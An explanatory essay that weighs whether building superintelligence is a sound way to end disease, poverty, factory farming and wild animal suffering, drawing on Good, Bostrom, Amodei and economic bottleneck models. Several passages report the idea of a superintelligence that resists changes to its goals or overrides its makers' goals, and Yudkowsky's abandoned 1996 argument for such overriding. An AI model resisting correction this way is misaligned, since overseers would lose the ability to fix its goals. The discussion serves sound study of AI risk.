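# Whether building superintelligence is a justified way to solve other large moral problems

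## What does it mean to solve moral problems by building superintelligence?

Some people who want to end disease, poverty or animal suffering think the best way is to build a superintelligence first. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. They expect it to find cures and ways to help animals faster than people ever would. This is the indirect route, as opposed to direct work, which targets one problem itself, for example by vaccinating children, giving money to poor households or campaigning for farm animals.

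In 2010, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, told investors that he planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The investors "were quite confused", he recalled in a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), but he meant it. By solving intelligence he meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or surpasses humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. By "everything else" he meant science and medicine, along with questions such as the nature of time, and his account of the pitch does not mention poverty or wild animals. He says that the second step has since widened to productivity and much else.

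Some animal advocates make the same argument half-jokingly. *Steering AI to care for animals, and soon* is a 2022 post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. One commenter reports hearing that the best way to improve the welfare of wild animals is to invent AGI and let it work out how. The commenter thought this was probably a joke, and objected that it doesn't explain how to get the AGI to care about wild animals. Another replied that they believe it, "not as a joke", but that it requires two things. Someone has to solve alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people generally, intend or value. Someone also has to ensure that the AGI cares about all sentient beings. An AI could meet the first requirement and fail the second, because its makers might not care about wild animals.

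### The first statements of the idea

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

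Quotations of Good often leave out that condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, gives the sentence but stops just before the condition. The condition is also strange, because the builders do not yet know how to control the machine and are counting on its cooperation to find out. Even so, Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

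In the 1990s, reaching superintelligence quickly became a guiding purpose for some people. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and he compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He called the event the Singularity, a point beyond which people can no longer extrapolate from the past. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, read Vinge as a teenager. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading Vinge, he wrote an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced it to a mailing list in a message titled *Sites* and quoted the essay's "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity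 as fast as possible.

Two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) argued that the haste was safe. He reasoned that most goals serve other goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch, which evolution has made unpleasant. A mind that questions the justification of every goal will eventually look for one that justifies itself. He thought that such a goal, if it exists, holds for every mind. The superintelligent "Powers" would know this goal or search for it, and they would be ethical so long as it could override any goals their makers had built in. He therefore warned programmers against installing anything like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which could backfire. If human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he did not, ethically speaking, care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

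The weak step in the argument is the assumption that a mind that questions a goal will give it up. A person can understand that evolution gave them a taste for sugar and still like sugar.

Yudkowsky abandoned the argument in stages. In 2001 he still treated the deliberate design of a friendly AI as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to be meaningless after all. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby, 2020) dates the change to roughly 2000 to 2003, and the posts describing it include "My Best and Worst Mistake" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". According to the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025), he later put the probability that superintelligence annihilates humanity above 95 per cent. (Torres also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives unaligned AI about a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning human extinction or the permanent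 loss of most of humanity's potential.) Throughout, Yudkowsky believed that people can build a superintelligence and that it would be overwhelmingly powerful. He stopped believing that it would be good without anyone making it so, and that was enough to reverse his view that it should be built as fast as possible.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the fullest early version of the argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve. He wrote that a superintelligence equipped with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and "unnecessary suffering of all kinds". The superintelligence would therefore first have to invent and build a second technology, one able to assemble things molecule by molecule. Bostrom also thought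 that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits.

Bostrom disagreed with Yudkowsky's 1996 view of a superintelligence's motives. He agreed that a superintelligence could be better than people at moral reasoning, to the extent that moral questions have answers that reasoning can reach. But he held that its designers would choose its goals, and that they could just as easily end up with a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He still thought the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

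### The argument in seven premises

None of these writers laid the argument out step by step. Written out in full, it needs something like the following.

1. The problems are grave.
2. Lack of intelligence is what holds back their solution.
3. People can build a superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence, or whoever controls it, would turn its abilities to these problems.
5. The benefits outweigh the risks and the costs.
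6. No better alternative exists.
7. It is morally permissible to use a superintelligence in this way.

Almost everyone agrees that disease and poverty are grave problems. Wild animal suffering, the harm that animals in the wild endure from causes such as hunger, disease, parasites, weather and predation, is less familiar as a moral problem. It could still be the largest of the three because there are so many wild animals. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) raises the possibility that insects, if they are sentient, might outweigh everything else on Earth.

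The premise about intelligence gets less attention than it should. Children still die of diseases that existing vaccines prevent, so a lack of scientific invention doesn't explain their deaths. A defender of the indirect route can fairly answer that getting vaccines to children, running a clinic and persuading a finance ministry are intellectual work too, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers general wisdom and social skills as well as science. The dispute is therefore about bottlenecks, the steps that limit how fast a whole process can go however fast the other steps become. A superintelligence would speed up a process whose slow step is thinking of any kind, but it may help much less if the slow step is waiting for a trial to run its course or for powerful people to want something different.

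Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy argues on its blog that attempts to turn computing power into health and happiness meet sharply diminishing returns, and uses computer chess as an example. For more than thirty years, computing power grew exponentially while the playing strength of chess programs rose only linearly. This is evidence against expecting benefits to grow exponentially with computing power. It is weaker evidence against the indirect route, because linear improvement was still enough for the programs to surpass every human player, and because computing power is only one ingredient of intelligence.

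Whether people can build a superintelligence at all depends in large part on Good's feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a version in which AI systems improve AI software. In its analysis, ordinary improvements that feed into the next round of research would be enough to start the process, without any sudden leap in ability. Whether each round yields enough improvement to sustain the next is an empirical question.

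AI systems already do some of the scientific work that supporters of the argument hope for. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow AI built for a single kind of task, learned from about 150,000 known protein structures to predict those of some 200 million proteins. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, describe a more general system that performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In the same conversation, published early in 2026, Hassabis said he did not think such systems were close to AGI yet. He said they could solve hard problems but not come up with a deep new conjecture, and could still make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone reworded the question. AI changes so fast that a list of weaknesses like this goes out of date within months. By June, at Stanford, he was predicting that in ten years people would look back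 and realise they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity". He runs one of the companies trying to build AGI, so he is not a neutral judge, but even he describes AGI as still to come.

A superintelligence might not be used to solve these problems, for more than one reason. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a well-meaning team that makes a mistake in the goal system and builds a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. It also describes a team that makes no technical mistake but builds a superintelligence to serve its own members or whoever paid for it. Alignment in the narrow sense, where the AI's goals match its makers' goals, would not prevent this. Bostrom adds a subtler failure, in which people get a world they asked for and find desirable, but irreversibly lose something essential to human flourishing.

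The remaining premises are comparative or moral. Even enormous benefits may not justify the risk that comes with them, and a risk worth taking may still be worse than another option. For example, a commenter on the animal post suggested that drones with image recognition could find and euthanise wild animals with no chance of survival, such as those in the path of a forest fire, without waiting for full AGI. Whether or not the idea is good, it shows that there are options besides building superintelligence and doing nothing. Someone could also accept every other premise and still deny that it is permissible for a laboratory to stake everyone's future on its plan without asking them, or for anyone to rebuild wild nature to suit human values.

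### Four conclusions that people run together

People who make this argument, and people who attack it, often slide between four claims:

- A superintelligence would solve these problems.
- People should build one.
- People should build one soon.
- Altruists should work on superintelligence instead of working on the problems directly.

The claim that a superintelligence would solve the problems is a forecast that does not account for risk. A person can fully accept it and still oppose building one, just as someone can believe a drug would cure them but refuse it because it might kill them first.

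Whether to build a superintelligence and when to build it are also separate questions, and Bostrom's own record shows how far apart the answers can lie. In the 2014 talk he still said that a superintelligence is something "you want in utopia". But he wanted civilisation to gain a certain amount of insight first, so that it could develop the technology in the correct way, and his best guess was that AI should arrive a little later than it would by default. He also wanted slower progress in computer hardware, faster progress on controlling AI, and a leading project many years ahead of its nearest rival, so that it could afford to slow down near the end and add safety measures. Eleven years earlier he had written "as soon as possible". The two positions are not flatly contradictory, since "with great care" could cover a good deal of waiting, but a laboratory that takes its instructions from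 the 2003 paper would behave quite differently from one that follows the talk. (He has since returned to the question of timing with a formal model, in 2026.)

The claim about altruists needs the most support, because it concerns what one more person or one more dollar would change. Even if a superintelligence would wipe out malaria, a donor could do more good by paying for bed nets this year if the laboratories already have so much money that the donation would make no difference to them. This is a question of opportunity cost, the good that the same money or effort would have done in its best other use. An early forum post, *So You Want to Save the World*, argued that the creation of superintelligence this century will determine the planet's future, that the outcome depends on solving certain technical problems beforehand, and that most people can therefore help best by donating to an organisation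 that works on those problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took the opposite view in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He allowed that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, but thought it less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and denied that the prospect removes the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change in the meantime.

### Building it and steering it

*So You Want to Save the World* largely takes the arrival of superintelligence for granted and asks readers for money to make it go well, not for help building it. Similarly, the post on AI and animals expects AI to determine most of what happens on Earth, and asks people who care about animals to steer the technology in animals' favor over the next few years, before faster progress makes it harder to influence. Both posts are about steering a technology that other people are building anyway. A person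 can do that work wholeheartedly while wishing that nobody was building AGI, so a good argument for steering it does not justify building it.

Builders can connect the two by arguing that someone will build a superintelligence whatever they do. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the gamble at some point. He thought humanity should do so before it has advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology weapons, but nanotechnology would not protect anyone from a badly made superintelligence.

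In the 2014 talk, Bostrom applied similar reasoning to nanotechnology itself, and the recommendation kept reversing. Society should fund nanotechnology because it promises better medicine and clean energy, but terrorists could use it, which is a reason not to. If responsible people hold back, though, irresponsible people will get there first, so society should fund it after all. But if the responsible people are already ahead, extra money only brings the danger closer and leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom went through several more reversals and saw no clear reason to think he had reached the last one. He said the same pattern of argument could apply to other technologies with large benefits and large dangers.

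The claim that superintelligence is inevitable also weakens the builders' own case, though they seldom mention this. If others will build it regardless, the cures will come regardless, and a particular laboratory can take credit only for the difference it makes. It might bring the cures sooner, which matters greatly to people who would otherwise die waiting, but also leaves less time for work on alignment. Or it might build a safer and more generous machine than a rival would have. In that case, most of the good comes from steering the technology, even if the builder employs the people who do it.

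## How much could greater intelligence speed up solutions to human problems?

Problems as different as cancer research, vaccine logistics and economic policy all need skilled thought, which is scarce. A good biologist takes decades to train and can work on only a few problems at a time. Money that pays for research on one disease usually does little for other problems. But the owners of an AI that thought as well as the best experts could copy it and put the copies to work on many problems at once. Cheap expert thought would help with every problem that is short of it. This leverage is the main reason to think that building superintelligence could work better than tackling each problem directly.

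Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in detail in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, but he also sells the technology, and he admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise its benefits. In the essay, he assumes that everything goes right and considers what would happen in the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run laboratory equipment or direct people through a computer. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" because the computers that trained the system could run millions of copies of it, each thinking perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

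### The compressed century

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR gene editing. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a period he calls the "compressed 21st century".

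He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent is what limits these discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make them, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries came later than they could have. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Successful projects often began as cheap side projects, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle.

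This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a better laboratory, better students and more grants, all of which help with the next one. The delay over CRISPR is also obvious only in hindsight, since biologists in 1990 knew of many other oddities in bacteria and couldn't tell which would matter. An AI that had read the whole literature could pick out more of the promising ones, but someone would still have to test them. The tenfold figure is an informed guess, and Amodei presents it as one.

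His predictions become less confident as the problems depend more on how people behave:

| Problem | What Amodei thinks could happen within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | What he thinks could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Disease in places that poverty and inequality keep from treatment |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases fall by 95 per cent or more | Some rare and difficult cancers |
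| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage that patients already have |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions, including depression and schizophrenia | Conditions that stem from the structure of the brain |
| Ageing | A human lifespan of about 150 years | Slow trials, unless researchers find reliable early signs of ageing |
| Poverty | In a "dream scenario", economic growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries | Corruption, weak institutions and governments that refuse the help |
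| War and dictatorship | Progress only if people fight for it | Better propaganda and surveillance for autocrats |

### How slow steps limit the gain

Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He rejects both the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

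He lists five things that limit those returns. Cells, animals and people grow and respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments prevent or delay many things that are technically possible. Finally, physical laws set limits that greater intelligence cannot change.

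A simple formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, shows how much a slow step matters:

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Here p is the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. The rest of the project, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the thinking time falls from p to p/s.

Suppose developing a new drug takes three years of thinking and seven years of growing cells, running trials and waiting for approval. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, those three years shrink to about 11 days, but the drug still takes just over seven years, so the whole project goes only 1.4 times as fast. Making thinking a million times faster would save at most another 11 days. However fast thinking becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1 / (1 − p), where p is the fraction of the original time spent thinking. A tenfold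 speed-up is therefore possible only if thinking takes up more than nine tenths of that time.

The formula measures how long one project takes from start to finish, not how many can run at once, so it doesn't by itself rule out Amodei's tenfold acceleration. If a thousand teams of AI researchers each started developing a drug today, none would finish for seven years, but then a thousand drugs might arrive together. Amodei thinks many of the big discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. This is why he finds a century of progress in ten years plausible, but is very sceptical of a century in one year. Parallel projects would also need more laboratories, animals and patients, which copying a model doesn't provide.

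The other reply to the formula is that better thinking can shorten the steps that aren't thinking. If a superintelligence found ways to make the remaining seven years go five times as fast, the drug in the example would take less than a year and a half, and the overall speed-up would be about seven. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to tell a small benefit from chance. The number of patients they need falls roughly with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth of the patients. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 after nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug is realistic. AI might also build better cell and animal models, so that fewer drugs fail in human trials.

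The Covid-19 vaccines were developed under favourable conditions. The virus was spreading so fast that the trials quickly collected enough infections to compare the groups, and governments paid for manufacturing before the results came in. A trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease has to wait until some of the participants would have developed the disease without the drug. Researchers could avoid the wait by measuring an early sign in the blood or brain, but they'd first need to show that changing the sign also prevents the disease, which can take years. Greater intelligence can therefore shorten many steps, but some much less than others.

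### Why the last few tasks matter so much

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones turns Amodei's question into an economic model. He treats research as a large set of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can also do. A laboratory divides its budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can. How fast that is depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how much poor performance on one task holds back the rest.

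In the most severe bottleneck, the worst-performed task limits everything. Jones's model then takes the same form as the formula above, with the share of tasks that machines do replacing p and their cost advantage over people replacing s. If machines do half the tasks, progress per dollar can at most double, even if the machines are infinitely good. The limit is higher if doing much more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when no such substitution is possible. With an elasticity of 0.5, still a fairly strong bottleneck, machines that do half the tasks could at most quadruple progress per dollar.

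In the model, extra intelligence also has diminishing returns. In the short run, improving machines by 1 per cent at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by 1 per cent multiplied by their share of research spending. If a laboratory spends a fifth of its budget on machines, making them 10 per cent better speeds up research by about 2 per cent. As the machines get better, their share of spending falls, so further improvements help less.

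Teaching machines new tasks can matter far more than making them better at tasks they already do. Under the strictest bottlenecks, raising the share of tasks that machines do from 90 to 99 per cent raises the limit on progress from ten times to a hundred times. So the hope for very fast progress rests mostly on AI that can do nearly everything, and less on AI that is brilliant at some things.

Economists find similar limits in the economy as a whole. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that a desktop computer user now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. The essay argues that automating intelligence could well raise economic growth above the roughly 2 per cent a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but that "weak links", the tasks that don't improve, will probably slow the change. Charles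 Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of key sectors of the American economy, though they call their draft very preliminary and warn that its numbers will change.

The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that this kind of model assumes a fixed set of tasks and underestimates how general-purpose AI will be. This objection is serious for superintelligence, which would leave few purely intellectual weak links. But slow physical processes would still constrain it, and people could refuse to go along with it.

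### What AI coding tools have changed so far

Software development is a good place to test these ideas because AI already does much of the work and developers don't have to wait for cells to grow. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covered three generations of AI tools between 2022 and 2026: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone. The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their output over the following months.

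The tools greatly increased the amount of code, but the increase was smaller at each later stage of production. Developers who adopted all three kinds of tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code, but they made only 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on about 50 per cent more projects and published about 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that other people can use).

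Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the need for people to review, combine and publish the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows, which implies a strong bottleneck. The bottleneck formula roughly fits a 17-fold increase in lines of code and a 1.3-fold increase in releases if writing code is about a quarter of the work. Coding agents tend to write long-winded code, which inflates the line count. Using commits instead gives a share of just over a third.

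The developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them as they began a busy period. To check this, the researchers looked at people who adopted two coding products that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by about 23 per cent, far less than the AI tools did. The figure for releases is less reliable. It leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. Most of the gain from agents that work alongside developers also comes from users of one product, Claude Code. They published 29 per cent more releases, while the estimates for users of two rival products are close to zero. That difference may reflect the skill of Claude Code's users rather than the product.

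Results from other studies conflict even on the first step. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19 per cent slower, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40 per cent. Their own results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, so measurements of older tools may be a poor guide to newer ones.

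The researchers also looked at how much people used the extra software. The number of new apps rose in three of the four large marketplaces they studied and hardly changed in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data can't show which.

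This supports the view that human bottlenecks limit what faster thinking can achieve, but only for today's tools. A superintelligence could review its own code, which would remove one of the slow steps, though users' time would still be limited. New medicines may be adopted more readily than new software, because patients badly want treatments such as an effective one for Alzheimer's disease, and there is less need for another app. Amodei notes that doctors and patients generally adopt new medicines once they exist.

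### When knowledge is what is missing

Alzheimer's disease is a strong case for the indirect route. Scientists don't understand its causes well enough. A protein called beta-amyloid plays some part, but the details seem very complicated. Patients and their families want a treatment, health systems would pay for one, and hardly anyone gains from the disease continuing. Amodei thinks the problem needs better tools for measuring what happens in the brain. If he's right, a large increase in scientific talent could do more against the disease than anything else.

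Many cancers and mental illnesses are similar, at least in part. Even for these problems, the case for the indirect route depends on AI directing experiments and inventing instruments as well as analysing existing results. Amodei expects AI to do nearly everything biologists do, and he thinks people who picture it as a tool for analysing data underestimate it.

### When the cure exists but does not arrive

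Malaria is different because people already know how to prevent and treat it. Bed nets and drugs work, but someone has to pay for them and keep delivering them to very large numbers of people in poor countries.

Extra intelligence could still help by making delivery more efficient, for example by predicting where outbreaks will occur and planning supplies. It could also find solutions that need less delivery. Health workers have to treat malaria each time a person catches it, so a vaccine that works after a single dose would make their task much easier. Researchers could also release mosquitoes that carry a bacterium that blocks the disease, or use a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. A few releases could then replace millions of separate treatments. AI is much better suited to discovering methods like these than to delivering treatments.

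Even so, Amodei guesses that only about half of the health benefits of AI would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. He thinks even this would take a huge effort from charities, governments and AI companies. Releasing a gene drive also needs permission from the countries where the mosquitoes live, and they might refuse.

### When people disagree or do not care enough

Extreme poverty is also partly a problem of delivery, but much of it persists because powerful people benefit from the way things are, or because those who could help choose not to. An official who takes bribes usually knows corruption harms the country, so better advice won't necessarily change his behaviour. Amodei says he is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent new technology. He still thinks good decisions matter a great deal, because several East Asian economies grew by about 10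 per cent a year in the late twentieth century after their governments made a few sound choices.

Amodei's dream scenario is 20 per cent growth a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, an income of $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure comes close to China's income of roughly $13,000, and that is before allowing for population growth. The scenario also requires governments to take an AI's advice about their economies, which he thinks some would be reluctant to do.

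War is harder still, because each side can use the same intelligence against the other. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy in the way he expects it to favour health. He proposes that a group of democracies get ahead in AI, use it to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support them. This plan depends on who has the most powerful AI, so greater intelligence worldwide would do little to help it. More intelligence can't make two governments want the same piece of land less, but it could prevent some wars, since governments sometimes fight because they misjudge their chances or miss a deal that both sides would accept.

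Factory farming shows how a technical solution can run into all of these obstacles. Many people hope that AI will perfect cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising and slaughtering an animal. If it were as tasty as ordinary meat and cheaper, people could eat meat without the suffering. For this to end most factory farming, someone has to direct enough AI at the problem, and the remaining science has to succeed. Companies have to build enormous factories, regulators in many countries have to approve the product, politicians have to lift or avoid bans on its sale, such as those in Florida and Italy, and shoppers have to choose it. All of this has to happen soon enough to help the animals. AGI would probably solve the science, but it wouldn't by itself persuade a senator who represents cattle farmers to oppose a ban.

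Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) examined which of these barriers current and near-term AI tools could reduce, assuming that no one builds AGI in the next five years. The research group expects AI to help partly with slow regulation, for example by checking applications and speeding up reviews. It leans towards thinking that AI cannot help with political bans, and finds it unclear whether AI can make shoppers more willing to buy cultivated meat.

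A chain like this can fail even when every step is likely to succeed. Five independent steps that each had an 80 per cent chance of success would all succeed only about a third of the time. These steps aren't independent, though. A cheap and delicious product would win over both shoppers and investors, but it could also frighten farmers into demanding more bans. Steps can also succeed after failing at first, because a government that bans a product can later lift the ban. Multiplying the chances therefore gives a fair warning about the next five years, but it is too pessimistic as a forecast for the next fifty.

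Genetically modified food shows how shoppers and governments can hold back a new technology. Hamilton argues in *Cultivated Meat* that the technology worked but the public didn't accept it. Thirty years on, the European Union regulates these foods so heavily that it effectively bans them. In the United States, more than 90 per cent of soybeans and corn are genetically modified, but these crops mostly go into products such as oil and syrup, where shoppers don't notice them. The American example also shows that a new food can take over a market if people hardly see it. Cultivated meat would be harder to hide, since it is meant to replace the steak on the plate.

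*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026), a forum post about the effects of transformative AI, estimates a more than 20 per cent chance that such AI will provide a technical plan for cultivated meat within 15 years. The plan wouldn't end factory farming, but by the post's guess it could make work against it 2 to 10 times as cost-effective. The post concludes that animal advocates should build up money, skills and research now and use more of them later. These numbers come from a simple model, not data, but if they are roughly right, superintelligence would make direct work more valuable instead of replacing it.

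Supporters of the indirect route can answer that this assumes today's politics. A superintelligence might design food that people prefer for its own sake, or find a settlement that compensates farmers enough that they drop their opposition. It might also persuade voters more effectively than any human campaigner, or make its owners so powerful that they could ignore regulators. A better product or a fair settlement would solve the problem by ordinary means. But if the plan relies on mass persuasion or overriding governments, its supporters have to defend that use of power as well as the benefit to animals.

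### Is intelligence the same as the power to achieve goals?

Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of intelligence. Lukas Gloor wrote *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent suffering in the far future. He defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Humans dominate other animals because they have more of it. Evolution did not select for the greatest possible intelligence, and human brains had to be small enough for birth, so he sees no reason to think that humans are near the limit. A machine could be much larger and faster than a brain, and engineers could copy and edit it.

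Gloor argues that AI is "the ultimate lever" for people who want to improve the distant future. Most of the good people do today fades as societies change. A superintelligence would try to keep its goals from changing, because a change would make it less likely to achieve the goals it already has. If it also gained control of the future, its goals could shape events for millions of years. Someone who influenced those goals would then have far more effect than someone who improved an institution or cured a disease today. His argument supports steering AI, not building it sooner. He thinks a superintelligence would by default be indifferent to human well-being, and he doesn't want people to rush.

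Magnus Vinding, who also writes about reducing suffering, responds to the essay in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He objects that people slide between two meanings of intelligence. One is the cognitive ability of a single mind, and the other is the general ability to achieve goals, which also depends on tools, energy, infrastructure and culture. A superintelligence defined as intelligent in the broad sense can do almost anything by definition. But AI researchers are working on cognitive ability, which doesn't provide those other things by itself.

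Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and power stations would produce no more energy. People might improve these things more quickly, but he thinks there are strict limits on how far they could go. He says most engines and energy systems already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only a couple of times. He adds that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has stayed fairly stable or declined slightly.

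Vinding is right that redefining intelligence doesn't give a clever program the power of a civilisation, but his examples are better evidence against an economic explosion than against new cures. A malaria vaccine doesn't require more efficient power stations, and people could build more power stations without improving the design. If everyone woke up brilliant, the world might have much the same machines for a while, but it would probably understand Alzheimer's disease much sooner. The objection also applies only partly to Amodei's version, because his AI would work through existing laboratories, companies and governments instead of having to replace them. It would then depend on the cooperation of the people who run them.

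Gloor's claim about leverage depends heavily on a single system gaining control of the future, which Vinding doubts will ever happen. If power stays spread across many people and machines, shaping the goals of one AI matters much less. Vinding thinks altruists should study their priorities more carefully before concentrating on AI, and that spreading good ideas may be the best way to influence how people use any technology. Their practical recommendations still overlap. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists raising concern for neglected kinds of minds as a promising way to influence AI. Vinding recommends much the same work because he expects it to do good whether or not a superintelligence ever arrives.

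## Could a superintelligence end suffering in nature?

Suffering in nature may be the largest moral problem of all, because wild animals vastly outnumber people and many of them die soon after they hatch. Most people want cures for malaria and Alzheimer's disease, but far fewer think anyone could solve this problem. People know very little about how to help wild animals on a large scale. If that ignorance is the main obstacle, a superintelligence might do more for wild animals than for anyone else.

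### How many wild animals are there?

Nobody has counted the world's wild animals, and the estimates are very rough. *The Case for Reducing Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015), an unfinished draft by two friends of the writer Brian Tomasik, who posted it online, estimates that there are about 60 billion land birds. It multiplies the number of breeding birds per square kilometre in each type of habitat by the area of that habitat. For reptiles, it uses a survey of small plots in a tropical rainforest, where reptiles were about eight times as common as birds, and assumes the same ratio everywhere on Earth. That ratio is probably too high for cool forests and grasslands.

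The number of animals matters morally only if they are sentient, meaning that they can have good or bad experiences. Sandler and Palmer (2025) review the evidence on sentience in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*. The table lists their assessment next to the draft's estimates.

| Group | Rough number alive at one time | Evidence that they are sentient |
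|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 60 billion | General agreement |
| Land mammals | 140 billion | General agreement |
| Land reptiles | 500 billion | Strong |
| Land amphibians | 700 billion | Strong |
| Fish | 13 trillion | Strong for bony fish |
| Insects | 1 million trillion | Contested, and only for some insects |

For comparison, the draft counts 7 billion people and 27 billion animals raised for food. Wild animals would still be the great majority even if several of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten. The size of the problem depends far more on whether insects can feel, because the figures imply about 77,000 insects for every fish. Insects could outweigh all the other groups together if they feel even a little, but if they feel nothing, most of the animals that matter are fish.

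### Why most animals die young

When a population stays the same size from one generation to the next, each pair of parents has, on average, two offspring that survive to breed, however many are born. By the draft's figures, a lioness might have 20 offspring in her lifetime, a female trout 20,000, and a female cod a million or more. So about 18 of 20 lion cubs and 999,998 of a million young cod die before they breed.

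Biologists use the term "r-strategists" for species that depend on having many young, and "K-strategists" for species, such as elephants, that have few young and look after them. Most small animals are r-strategists. Their young starve, freeze, fall ill or are eaten.

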